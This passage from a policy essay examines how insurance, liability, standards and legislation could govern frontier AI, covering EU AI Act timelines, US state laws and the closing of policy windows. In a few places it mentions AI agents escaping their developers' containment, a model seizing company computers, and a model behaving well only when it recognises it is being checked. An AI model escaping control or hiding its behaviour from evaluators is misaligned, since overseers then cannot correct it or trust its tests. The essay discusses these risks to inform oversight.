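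The insurers Trout consulted might charge 6 to 10 percent of the coverage limit each year, or $120 million to $200 million for $2 billion of cover. Nuclear operators pay about 0.2 percent of the limit for their first layer, and cyber insurance usually costs between 0.05 and 0.5 percent. If the experts in the example are roughly right, most of the AI premium would be a surcharge for ambiguity.

Weil hopes the surcharge will reward openness, but it will do so only if insurers can understand what developers show them. Otherwise, every frontier developer will pay the same surcharge, however careful it is. Trout thinks even a crude charge would help, because competition may be pushing companies to build and release too much AI, and a higher cost would slow them down.

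Trout's best evidence that insurers can price rare disasters comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study used insurers' premiums to calculate that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operating one reactor. A 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. Researchers later compared both figures with actual accidents and found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

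This is impressive, but insurers also charge for expenses, profit and uncertainty, so their premiums may make them look more pessimistic than they were. The Three Mile Island accident also happened after the earlier report and before the 1981 study, so only the study could take it into account. And nuclear insurers have raised their maximum cover little since 1957 after inflation, which suggests they are still unwilling to risk money on their estimates for a larger disaster.

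Cyber insurers also withstood some difficult periods. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost them about $3 billion, but claims that year came to only about 32 percent of premiums. Trout attributes the surge in claims in 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, because criminals exploited the sudden shift to remote work. However, ransomware claims had already started to rise in 2019. Cyber insurers' profits may also come more from exclusions and low coverage limits than from accurate pricing.

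Life insurers, which had studied past epidemics and held money in reserve for one, coped fairly well with the pandemic. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not expected long lockdowns, and courts ruled that some of the clauses they had relied on did not exclude the losses. Terrorism insurers did even worse in 2001 because they had never seriously considered an attack on the scale of September 11.

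Trout concludes that insurers deal reasonably well with dangers they have thought of, even when they do not know how likely those are, and badly with dangers they have not. He wants AI insurers to search systematically for new threats. This would help, but life insurers had data from earlier pandemics, while an AI insurer can list biological attacks and escaped models among its risks and still have almost nothing to base a price on.

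Long delays between selling a policy and receiving claims would make pricing harder still. Insurers sold policies in the 1950s and 1960s to companies that used asbestos, and faced huge claims decades later when workers fell ill. A developer that lets anyone download its model cannot take it back, and someone could misuse it years after the policy ended. Insurers can avoid this problem by covering only claims made during the policy year, but victims of later misuse would then be covered only if the developer was still insured when they made their claims.

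### Harms that money cannot repair

Courts compensate families for deaths even though money cannot undo them, and the prospect of paying can make companies more careful. This deterrent fails when the harm is so large that nobody could pay for it, or when the courts no longer function. If an AI system killed everyone, no one would be left to pay or receive compensation.

The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* concludes that only rules that apply before the harm can work. It calls for licences, independent tests before release, and legal power to stop dangerous activities. Its criticism of insurance is a little too broad, because an insurer can also demand tests before it sells a policy. But the insurer makes those demands to protect its own money, which is a tiny part of what such a catastrophe would destroy.

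Weil proposes another way to make developers consider these harms. When a company narrowly avoids a catastrophe but still does some damage, a court could award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. The court would set them high enough to reflect the catastrophe the company risked.

Suppose a developer's poor containment creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $10 trillion catastrophe, and a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller escape that leads to a lawsuit. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion a year. If the court awards $10 billion in punitive damages after a smaller escape, the developer can expect to pay the same amount, $1 billion a year. It then has the right incentive to improve its containment, even though it could never pay for the catastrophe.

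The court would need to know how often escapes like this turn into catastrophes, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred. Existing law would also limit the award, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be constitutional. If the smaller escape did $5 million of harm, the court would probably have to keep punitive damages below $50 million, when it would need to award $10 billion. A legislature might get around this limit by creating a large fine for near misses, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

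The threat of such damages would also give developers a reason to hide near misses, so it would have to be combined with strict reporting rules and protection for whistleblowers. And if some kinds of catastrophe are likely to happen without a smaller accident first, courts may have no near miss to punish.

### Do ordinary precautions prevent the worst disasters?

Weil's case for insurance does not depend on solving these problems, because he expects precautions against ordinary claims to help prevent catastrophes too. This is convincing for some disasters, since keeping a model inside its test environment stops it from breaking into a company's network and also from attacking a power grid.

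A good record on small accidents can be misleading about the risk of large ones. In 2005 a tower at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled with fuel, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had treated its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. Measures that stop workers from slipping or cutting themselves do not prevent that kind of explosion. An AI insurer could make the same mistake if it judged a developer by how rarely its chatbot gave customers bad advice.

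Biological weapons are a difficult case because safeguards against them might not prevent any ordinary claims, and could annoy legitimate researchers and drive away the developer's customers.

A developer might also keep its most capable model for its own use. The model would have no customers, so most early failures would harm only the developer and would not lead to complaints or lawsuits. But if the model helped to design its successors or gained control of the company's computers, the consequences could be much worse than those of a faulty product. An insurer that mainly studied customers' claims would miss this risk.

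Better performance on ordinary tasks could also increase the danger. Companies will give an agent more authority if it seldom makes mistakes, which is usually sensible. But a model might behave well because it has learned to recognise when people are checking it. Fixing the faults that customers notice would not solve this problem, and could lead companies to trust the model with systems where a single failure would be disastrous. To find the problem, the insurer would have to pay for tests designed to catch deception, even though it might never receive a claim that justified the expense.

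## How long laws, standards and insurance take to come into force

Private rules take time to come into force, as laws do, though advocates of private regimes expect them to move faster than governments. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* points out that the EU AI Act took more than three years to pass. The way to compare private rules with laws is by lead time, which runs from when a rule or institution is proposed to when it first has a real effect.

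| Rule | Kind | Proposed | Adopted | First duty or effect | Earliest enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: banned uses | Public | April 2021 | June 2024 | February 2025 | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Public | During negotiations after April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | Public | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | December 2027 |
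| EU AI Act: high-risk AI inside regulated products | Public | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Public | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Public | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 (registration from November 2026) | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315: yearly audits | Public | 2025–26 session | Mid-2026 | 2028 | 2028 |
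| Verisk's AI exclusions | Private | 2025 | When a state accepts an insurer's filing | January 2026 | The first claim |
| New condition at a yearly policy renewal | Private | Any time | At renewal, up to a year later | The same day | The next claim |
| Revision of AIUC-1 | Private | Continuous | Early 2026, then July 2026 | Probably by the next yearly audit | The same audit |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Private | Before 2023 | 2023 | None, since it is voluntary | None |
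| EN 18286, the first standard for the AI Act | Private | May 2023 | June 2026 | Legal effect from October 2026 | December 2027, when the duty it supports begins |

The European dates come mainly from the law firm Cooley and from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026.

The fastest rules in the table are private, but one of the slowest is private too. SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, took about a year to go from introduction to legal force. An insurer may have to wait just as long to change a client's policy. The first European standard for the AI Act took nearly three and a half years to gain legal effect.

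These differences in timing depend more on how many people have to agree than on whether the rule is public or private. A single insurer can rewrite its terms if state regulators do not object. About 200 participants from 22 countries took part in one meeting of the European committee on AI standards in November 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce.

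How long a rule takes to come into force also depends on how much it demands. Leading developers had already begun to publish safety frameworks when California made them compulsory. Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, by contrast, companies must prove that a hiring tool or a medical device meets requirements for which few agreed tests existed.

Lead times also depend on the starting date. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, which the governor vetoed that September. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, it took California almost two years to bring a law into force. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor didn't sign it until December, and the final amendments followed in spring 2026. Developers must start to register in November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining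 AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

A duty can also exist for some time before anyone enforces it. Developers of general-purpose models had to follow the AI Act from August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them until a year later. Similarly, an insurer's conditions bind the client from the first day of the policy, but an insurer that does no monitoring may discover a breach only when the client makes a claim.

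### Europe's late standards

Since 1985, EU legislators have put broad requirements into law and left the technical detail to private standards organisations. The European Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission first requests a standard. For AI, it sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, which set up a joint AI committee in June 2021. The committee's experts draft the text, the public can comment on it, and national standards bodies normally vote on the result. The Commission then reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

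That citation gives companies a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the parts of the law it covers. For example, Article 17 of the AI Act requires sellers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of procedures for designing, documenting and maintaining their products. EN 18286 sets out those procedures. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can follow EN 18286 and expect regulators to accept that it complies with Article 17, unless they have evidence that it does not.

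The company can prove its compliance in some other way, but Smith, who writes a newsletter that covers AI standards, says this is more complicated and more expensive. A standard written by a private committee therefore has much of the force of law. In a 2016 case about building materials, the EU's highest court treated these standards as part of EU law and said that the Commission had to monitor how they were made. The Commission says it is not allowed to interfere with their technical content. Seven of its officials follow the AI committee's meetings as observers without a vote.

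The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, and set a deadline of April 2025. The committee knew this was ambitious. In a 2024 CEN-CENELEC presentation, it asked how to build solid standards in two years instead of the usual three to five. The committee missed the April deadline, and the Commission extended it to August 2025, which the committee also missed.

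Officials told the committee that a shortage of technical expertise was largely to blame. Smith adds that the committee is one of the largest and most diverse in memory, and that the law calls for standards on matters that have no established practice. Existing international standards helped only partly. ISO 42001 leaves out some of the AI Act's requirements, so the committee also had to write EN 18286.

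Agreeing on the drafts took a long time. According to ETUC, the group writing the risk-management standard had to work through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text. The Commission found so many problems in the cybersecurity draft that its drafters began a comprehensive rewrite. DIN, the German standards body, lists April 2024 as the start of the risk-management project and June 2026 as the date of the public draft.

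CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out the emergency measures the two bodies took in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. A standard that did well in the public consultation could skip the final vote, and the committee would then deal with the consultation comments in the next version. This saves time, but the first version may be published with faults that commenters have already pointed out. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the shortcuts could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

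When a small group finishes the drafts, it is also more important to know who its members are. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, had complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. When the campaigners asked which organisations the experts belonged to, the Commission answered that it held no documents with that information. In November 2026 the Ombudsman called for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

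CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June 2026 and published it in July. It gained legal effect on 14 October, 41 months after the first request, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. The committee spent about 30 of those months on the draft that went to public consultation. The Commission's final review took about three, so slow official sign-off was not the main cause of the delay. The other requested standards were further behind. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists the standards on risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and data quality as still in draft in July, and they had not appeared by October.

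The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems partly because the standards were late. Under the original timetable, companies would have had to meet the rules for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, without the standards meant to show them how. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to link the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, 16 months later than first planned for stand-alone systems and 12 months later for AI inside regulated products. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists the late standards among its reasons. According to Mondaq, it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

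Standards bodies were only partly to blame for the delay. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* reports that member states struggled to appoint enforcers. The amending law also mentions the slow national authorities. But the original law had made companies' easiest route to compliance depend on standards from private committees, which could not finish them in time.

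Europe has had similar delays before. Smith recalls that manufacturers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for an expensive outside assessment instead of checking their own products. The revision of a cement standard has taken more than a decade and is still unfinished, and Smith says AI is probably harder to standardise than cement.

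The biggest gap in standards concerns frontier developers. The European Parliament notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. Developers can follow a code of practice that the Commission endorsed, but the code does not give them a presumption of conformity. If the Commission requested standards in January 2027 and the first took as long as EN 18286, it would gain legal effect in mid-2030. The committee has learned from its first attempt and may be faster next time, but it would also be writing about systems that change more quickly than a company's quality-control procedures.

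### Lead times and the pace of AI

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated a slower doubling time of 4.2 months, using tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time.

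The first audits under Illinois' law are due in 2028, which begins about 18 months after the law's signing. If the length of task that AI models can manage doubles every four months, it would double 4.5 times in those 18 months, a roughly 23-fold increase. If models can manage a 16-hour task at the signing, their successors at the start of 2028 would manage about 360 hours of work, or nine working weeks.

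This result depends on the doubling time. METR's figure of 89 days would give a factor of about 70, while its figure of seven months for the longer period from 2019 to 2025 would give only about 6. Nobody can be confident which rate will apply up to 2028. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, a level the strongest models had already reached by spring 2026.

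When the Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023, the leading model was GPT-4, whose limit METR puts at tasks of about three and a half minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives a limit of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The length of task that leading models could complete therefore grew more than 270-fold before the committee approved its first standard.

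Private regimes have to cope with the same pace. If an insurer revises its terms once a year, there is time for three doublings between revisions, which is growth by a factor of 8. AIUC-1's tests take place at least every three months, which leaves time for growth by a factor of about 1.7. Frequent testing gives private regimes an advantage over most laws, provided that the testers also make the tests harder.

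But these factors do not measure risk. A model that can finish nine weeks of programming is not 23 times as dangerous as one that can finish two days of it. The danger might jump when a model gains one skill, such as helping someone design a pathogen, or it might hardly change if the developer improves the model's safeguards at the same rate. METR's tasks are also mostly software work, and a model that succeeds half the time may be too unreliable for anyone to give it much authority.

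A law can also remain useful as models improve. A duty to undergo an annual audit applies to whatever model the company has that year. More specific rules, such as the terms of an insurance policy that covers only one named model, become outdated sooner.

General rules last longer partly because they leave more undecided. The draft European standard on risk management requires companies to set objective criteria for how much risk they will accept but, according to DIN's summary, does not specify an acceptable level. That may keep the text current for years, but it leaves the auditor to judge how much risk is acceptable, which is the hardest question. An auditor who lacks the skill to judge this will probably accept the company's own criteria.

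### The time it takes to become competent

The dates in the table show when a regime can begin, which may be years before it can do its job well.

Laws and standards take time to come into force partly because they need trained auditors. ISO published its AI management standard in 2023 but did not publish requirements for the bodies that certify companies against it until 2025. Certifiers that started in between had no AI-specific rules for their own work. California's new duties for AI auditors begin in 2029, as Mondaq reports, a year after Illinois expects its first audits.

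Public and private regimes also compete for people who can test frontier models. Insurers, auditors, licensed verifiers and government agencies all need them, and AI companies can usually pay them more. When the Commission reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025, it assigned about a dozen officials, and the committee was short of experts. Another regime would not add specialists, at least at first, and could slow down the existing regimes.

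Insurers also need claims data, which they can collect only after they sell policies. Cowbell's policy for AI losses starts on 1 January 2027, so its first customers will complete a year of cover at the end of 2027. Some claims will take longer, because an injured person may need months to find a lawyer and years to win a case. By then many customers will have replaced the model that caused the injury. The data will still be useful for faults that persist from one model to the next, such as giving an agent more access than it needs, but it may be of little use for new ones. The cyber insurance market took about twenty years to mature, by CSIS's estimate, and computer networks were changing more slowly than AI models are.

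Insurers and auditors can shorten the wait by testing systems themselves, but insurers have to bargain with developers for access to frontier models. Legislation may be a quicker way to get access, because a statute can require every large developer to admit an auditor from a fixed date.

Audit firms in Illinois could use 2027 to hire engineers and practise on models whose developers volunteer. If they wait for their first paying clients, the audits of 2028 will probably consist mostly of reading documents, because firms can learn to do that much faster than they can learn to find a dangerous ability in a model.

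## Why the chance to regulate might pass

Long lead times would matter less if governments could start regulating AI whenever they liked. Many people think they can't, and warn that the window for regulation is closing. They may mean several different things by this. AI systems may outgrow the agencies that oversee them, or spread to so many developers that no agency can find them all. The public may lose interest, AI companies may become too powerful, or legislators may commit themselves to weak rules. Some people also fear that a disaster will make legislators act hastily. These predictions call for different responses. A legislator who expects public interest to fade should pass something soon, while one who worries about being stuck with bad rules should hesitate.

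### Kingdon's policy windows

John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied how issues reach a government's agenda, developed the idea of a policy window. Martino (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content*, applies his theory to age ratings for music and summarises it as three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions, often for years before anyone wants them. In the politics stream, elections, public opinion and lobbying change what legislators are willing to do. When the three streams meet, a window opens, and people who have been promoting a solution, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, have a chance to get it adopted.

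Kingdon thought policy windows seldom stay open for long. They can close because legislators believe they have dealt with the problem, because an attempt fails and they move on, or because the event that caused concern drops out of the news.

By this account, Washington had a better chance to regulate AI in December 2026 than it had that spring. The break-in at Hugging Face in July had shown that AI agents could escape their developer's control, and Fathom and others had already drafted schemes for licensed verifiers. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice.

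The theory explains past laws better than it predicts how long a window will stay open. The streams are also less independent in AI than Kingdon assumed, because the same few companies cause the incidents, comment on the bills and lobby the legislators.

### What could close the window

AI capabilities can quickly outgrow a law. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the research institute LawAI, gives the example of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model it was built on. The whole project cost more, but the bill's threshold would still have looked badly out of date, and changing it would have required another bill.

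Waiting for better evidence does not solve this problem. In July 2026, a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly described an "evidence dilemma", according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). Like Collingridge's dilemma, it arises because the technology often changes before the evidence arrives. This gap makes delay more damaging, but regulation is still possible because legislators can amend an outdated law or hire more experts.

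The spread of capable models is harder to reverse. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, explains that a base model is the easiest thing to regulate because building one takes scarce resources, such as hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. The UN panel estimates that the United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15 percent. This concentration worries the panel, but it also leaves inspectors with few places to visit.

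They will lose that advantage for any given ability once many companies can build a model that has it or anyone can download one. They may keep the advantage for newer abilities, as long as those still require enormous data centres. The chance to regulate may therefore pass years earlier for some dangerous abilities than for others. In his early 2026 essay *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, Brundage says there are already too few qualified auditors to examine hundreds of AI companies rigorously. He wants to concentrate on the top few dozen at most, even though he thinks the 70th most capable company could pose significant risks within a year or so.

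Brundage also gives evidence that companies are resisting regulation more effectively. He blames industry lobbying for weakening California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and points to the rise in 2025 of super PACs, political funds with no spending limit, devoted to stopping meaningful AI rules. The Centre for Future Generations adds that big technology companies have repeatedly threatened during negotiations to withdraw their services from whole regions. That threat would be more powerful if hospitals and government offices depended on AI. But industry lobbying does not always succeed. Connecticut's governor signed the state's broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had asked him to veto it, Broadband Breakfast reports.

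The prediction that public attention will fade has little support at the moment. A more likely problem, which Kingdon described, is that legislators will conclude someone has already dealt with the matter. In September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for internal controls, a safety team, outside audits or evaluations, and a board committee, but it creates no enforceable federal requirements, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. Members of Congress could still cite it as a reason not to act.

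Early rules can also get in the way of better ones. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home audio taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. They also criticise the EU AI Act for writing a focus on models rather than companies into statute. It is now often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has made a new one, and so takes on all the duties that brings.

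### Warnings with a date

In an October 2024 post, Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months, saying the window for "proactive risk prevention" was closing fast. It pointed out that the best score on a test of real programming problems had risen from about 2 percent to 49 percent in a year. Anthropic wanted transparency about safety policies, incentives to make those policies good, and simple, narrowly focused rules. It preferred a federal law but accepted state laws as a backstop. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it offered its own safety policy as a prototype for regulation and would have found a law based on it easier to follow than some rivals would.

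By the time the eighteen months ended in April 2026, California and New York had passed their transparency laws, and the EU had introduced duties for general-purpose models, though it could not yet fine anyone for breaking them. The US government had pulled back. Winter and Bullock recount that the Biden administration had proposed a rule requiring about five companies to report regularly on their most advanced models, and that the proposal went no further after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Governments had therefore met much of Anthropic's first request and little of its second. Brundage complained that a developer could comply with SB 53 by publishing a "garbage" safety policy, and that no outsider had to check whether the developer followed it.

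Connecticut, Illinois and California all passed laws on AI assessments or audits in the five months after Anthropic's April deadline, so its warning was wrong if it meant that legislatures would stop acting. But the warning was about preventing harm in advance, and in that sense it has held up better. The Hugging Face break-in came less than three months after the deadline, before any American law required an independent audit of a frontier developer. According to LawAI, Anthropic was among the organisations that disclosed failures to contain AI agents that summer. Nobody knows whether an audit would have prevented any of these incidents.

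Anthropic has since asked for stricter regulation. In June 2026, its chief executive called for binding audits and a government agency with the power to block systems that pose unacceptable risks, according to Developments Today's *Anthropic is shifting from transparency to enforcement*.

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024), who worked at the AI policy think tank KIRA, thought campaigners had already asked too much of their first chance to regulate AI. In his view, the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 opened a window that was "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". Campaigners sought rules against dangers that did not exist yet, so the rules would have immediate costs and distant benefits. Some had also stressed the danger of AI-designed pathogens, and lost credibility when evidence suggested that the models of the time added little to it. The opponents of SB 1047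 had also got to know one another and learned which arguments worked.

The super PACs suggest that Leicht was right to expect a better organised opposition. But the failure of SB 1047 did less damage than he feared, because the same senator got the milder SB 53 into law a year later. Leicht also recommended putting more effort into government AI safety institutes, which had drawn less opposition. The American institute still exists under another name, but its independence is in question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

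Brundage had set the tightest deadline. In late 2024 he wrote that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025. It still had none in December 2026. Because he said what the country needed, rather than what would happen without it, it is hard to check whether he was right. In his essay he concedes that much of the chance has gone, and proposes to prevent perhaps 80 percent of the risk with 20 percent of the effort that a slower technology would have allowed. These percentages are not measurements. Brundage founded AVERI, an organisation that promotes audits of AI companies, and new audit requirements would help its cause.

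He also criticised people in AI companies and government who had decided that nothing could happen in an election year, because that belief would be self-fulfilling. Several states then passed laws that year, but Congress did not pass the federal compromise he hoped for.

The UN panel's warning is harder to test because it would be consistent with almost any outcome. The panel said in July 2026 that the window for global oversight was open but might not stay open much longer. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence without setting rules. The panel found more than 40 sets of AI governance principles and guidelines worldwide, few of them tested, so a shortage of written principles is evidently not the main obstacle.

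OpenAI joined in on 9 September with *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, in which Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, called for mandatory federal safety rules before Congress adjourned. He admitted that frontier developers "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks. He also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had earlier declined to support, and said a recent jump in capabilities had changed the company's mind.

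Companies seldom ask to be regulated, so OpenAI's request is some evidence that its leaders were worried. But parts of the request would require little of the company. SB 813, one of the four bills, does not oblige any developer to undergo an assessment. OpenAI may also have had other motives, since it had just been through an embarrassing summer and a single national law would be simpler for it than many state laws. With a month left before Congress adjourned, there was little sign of the law Lehane wanted.

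### The fight over state laws

Most American rules on frontier AI come from the states, so a federal law could do a lot of damage if it barred states from legislating (pre-emption) and put little in place of their rules. The dates in the table come mainly from Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

| Date | Event | Result for state laws |
|---|---|---|
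| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill | States remain free to legislate |
| 11 December 2025 | An executive order creates a task force to sue states over AI laws and denies some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | States risk lawsuits and lost funding |
| 12 February 2026 | The White House tells Utah's senate leader that a frontier AI bill, HB 286, is "unfixable" | The bill dies in the state senate |
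| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | None without a statute |
| 14 May 2026 | Colorado replaces its 2024 AI law while xAI and the Justice Department are suing over it | A weaker law, according to the privacy group EPIC |
| 4 June 2026 | A draft House bill proposes to override state laws on model development for three years | None, since the sponsors split up the draft |
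| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comments on a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules | None yet |
| 23 July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act proposes a narrower override with no end date | None unless it passes |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan proposes to override only state laws weaker than the federal bill | Stronger state laws would survive |

Congress had not overridden any state's AI law in the year and a half after the Senate vote, and the leading bill had shifted in the states' favour. Pressure from the White House may have done more to hold back state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Utah's bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent before the White House wrote a letter opposing it. The bill then failed, though it might have failed anyway, and the setback may be temporary. Its Republican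 author, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator with almost 70 percent of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

The industry reasonably complains that state laws conflict. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, told a panel on 1 December that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it, Keith reports. Small companies have the fewest resources to sort this out. CCIA also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but this is less persuasive because most of that sum is extra tax revenue its own economist expects from faster AI adoption.

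Fiefia told the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He and 202 other state lawmakers had signed a letter in June opposing the proposed three-year freeze. They feared that companies would use the freeze in court to attack state laws in general. A freeze would also stop states from responding to dangers that appeared during those three years, and Congress might not respond either.

According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the National Governors Association proposed on 22 November that the federal government oversee national and international risks, while states keep control over how people use AI in areas the states already regulate. This is sensible if Congress acts. But if states left catastrophic risks to the federal government and Congress passed nothing, those risks would have less oversight than they do now.

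Trahan's plan avoids that problem, but somebody would have to decide which state laws are stronger than the federal law. A state law might require faster incident reports but less thorough audits, and a developer could ask a court to strike down the entire state law.

The November election makes it less likely that Congress will impose a weak national standard, but it doesn't guarantee a strong one. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. If they all vote together, they will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that stop opponents from blocking a bill by filibuster. To override a presidential veto, they will need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks that at current levels of concern an AI bill could probably get 60 votes but not enough to override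 a veto. He campaigns for stronger AI rules and would like the 60 votes to be within reach. His estimate fits the administration's position. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

A stalemate in Washington would leave the states in charge, and Democrats now control the governments of six more of them.

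### Would a later chance be better?

The summer of 2026 is the best evidence that the chance to regulate returns after it has passed. After the break-ins, OpenAI changed its position on several bills and California passed two laws on AI assessments and audits. The United States and China agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents, which fits the Centre for Future Generations' suggestion that governments might cooperate only after something has gone wrong. In November more than two dozen House members joined a new AI safety caucus. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus intends to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction, so Congress may be quicker to regulate after the next incident.

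These incidents attracted much attention but produced few binding rules. California's scheme and the White House accord are both voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised a voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it.

Waiting for a later chance to regulate also works only if the incident that prompts it is mild enough to recover from. The Hugging Face break-in was serious, but people could see what had happened and repair the damage. An engineered pandemic would motivate legislators to act, but too late to prevent it. Leicht accepts that his advice to wait is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without a smaller accident first.

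The objection that urgency produces bad law is stronger. Anthropic raised it in 2024, when it warned that delay could lead to "knee-jerk regulation" that obstructs progress without preventing harm. The federal response to the summer's incidents has so far been too weak, but a deadlier accident could make it too harsh. Legislators in a hurry tend to use whatever proposal is ready, so people who draft good bills and test them in a few states can influence the eventual law even if their first attempts fail.

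Slower technical progress would help with some of these problems. If the length of the tasks that AI models can manage doubled every four months, it would grow about 500-fold during a three-year freeze on state laws. If it doubled once a year, it would grow eightfold, and agencies would have a much better chance of keeping up. They would also have more time before dangerous models became widespread. But slower progress would not weaken a super PAC or repeal a bad federal statute, and it might make the public lose interest sooner.

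### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare now and decide later how strictly to regulate, an approach they call radical optionality. They accept that AI might transform society within ten years, but think nobody can yet say which rules would help. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years, so a government that waits for certainty will have to improvise, which they compare to staying up all night before an exam.

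The proposals are mostly about information. Developers would report to a federal office on their most advanced models and publish the less sensitive details. Auditors would check whether a developer's safety policy is adequate and whether the developer follows it. Employees could report serious dangers to the government without losing their jobs, even if the company had broken no law. Governments would test models themselves and pay for more independent testers. An agency would define which models count as frontier models, so that it could update the definition without a new statute. Some rules could take effect only after a particular event, such as a model showing a dangerous ability.

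An invented example shows why the capacity to spot a danger from AI and respond to it could be worth paying for. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI will cause a $200 billion disaster unless the government adopts a strict rule, which would prevent the disaster but cost $30 billion in lost benefits. Building the capacity costs $1 billion.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never regulate | $40 billion |
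| Adopt the strict rule now | $30 billion |
| Build capacity, and the warning always comes in time | $7 billion |
| Build capacity, and the warning comes in time half the time | $24 billion |
| Build capacity, and the warning never comes in time | $41 billion |

With these numbers, preparing is better than regulating immediately if the warning comes in time in at least about a third of the cases where AI turns out to be dangerous. The example favors early regulation by assuming that a rule written today would work as well as one written with better information. But if the disaster were larger and cost $2 trillion, the warning would have to come in time in about 94 percent of dangerous cases. People who expect such a disaster, or doubt that anyone would foresee it, can accept Winter and Bullock's reasoning and still want strict rules now.

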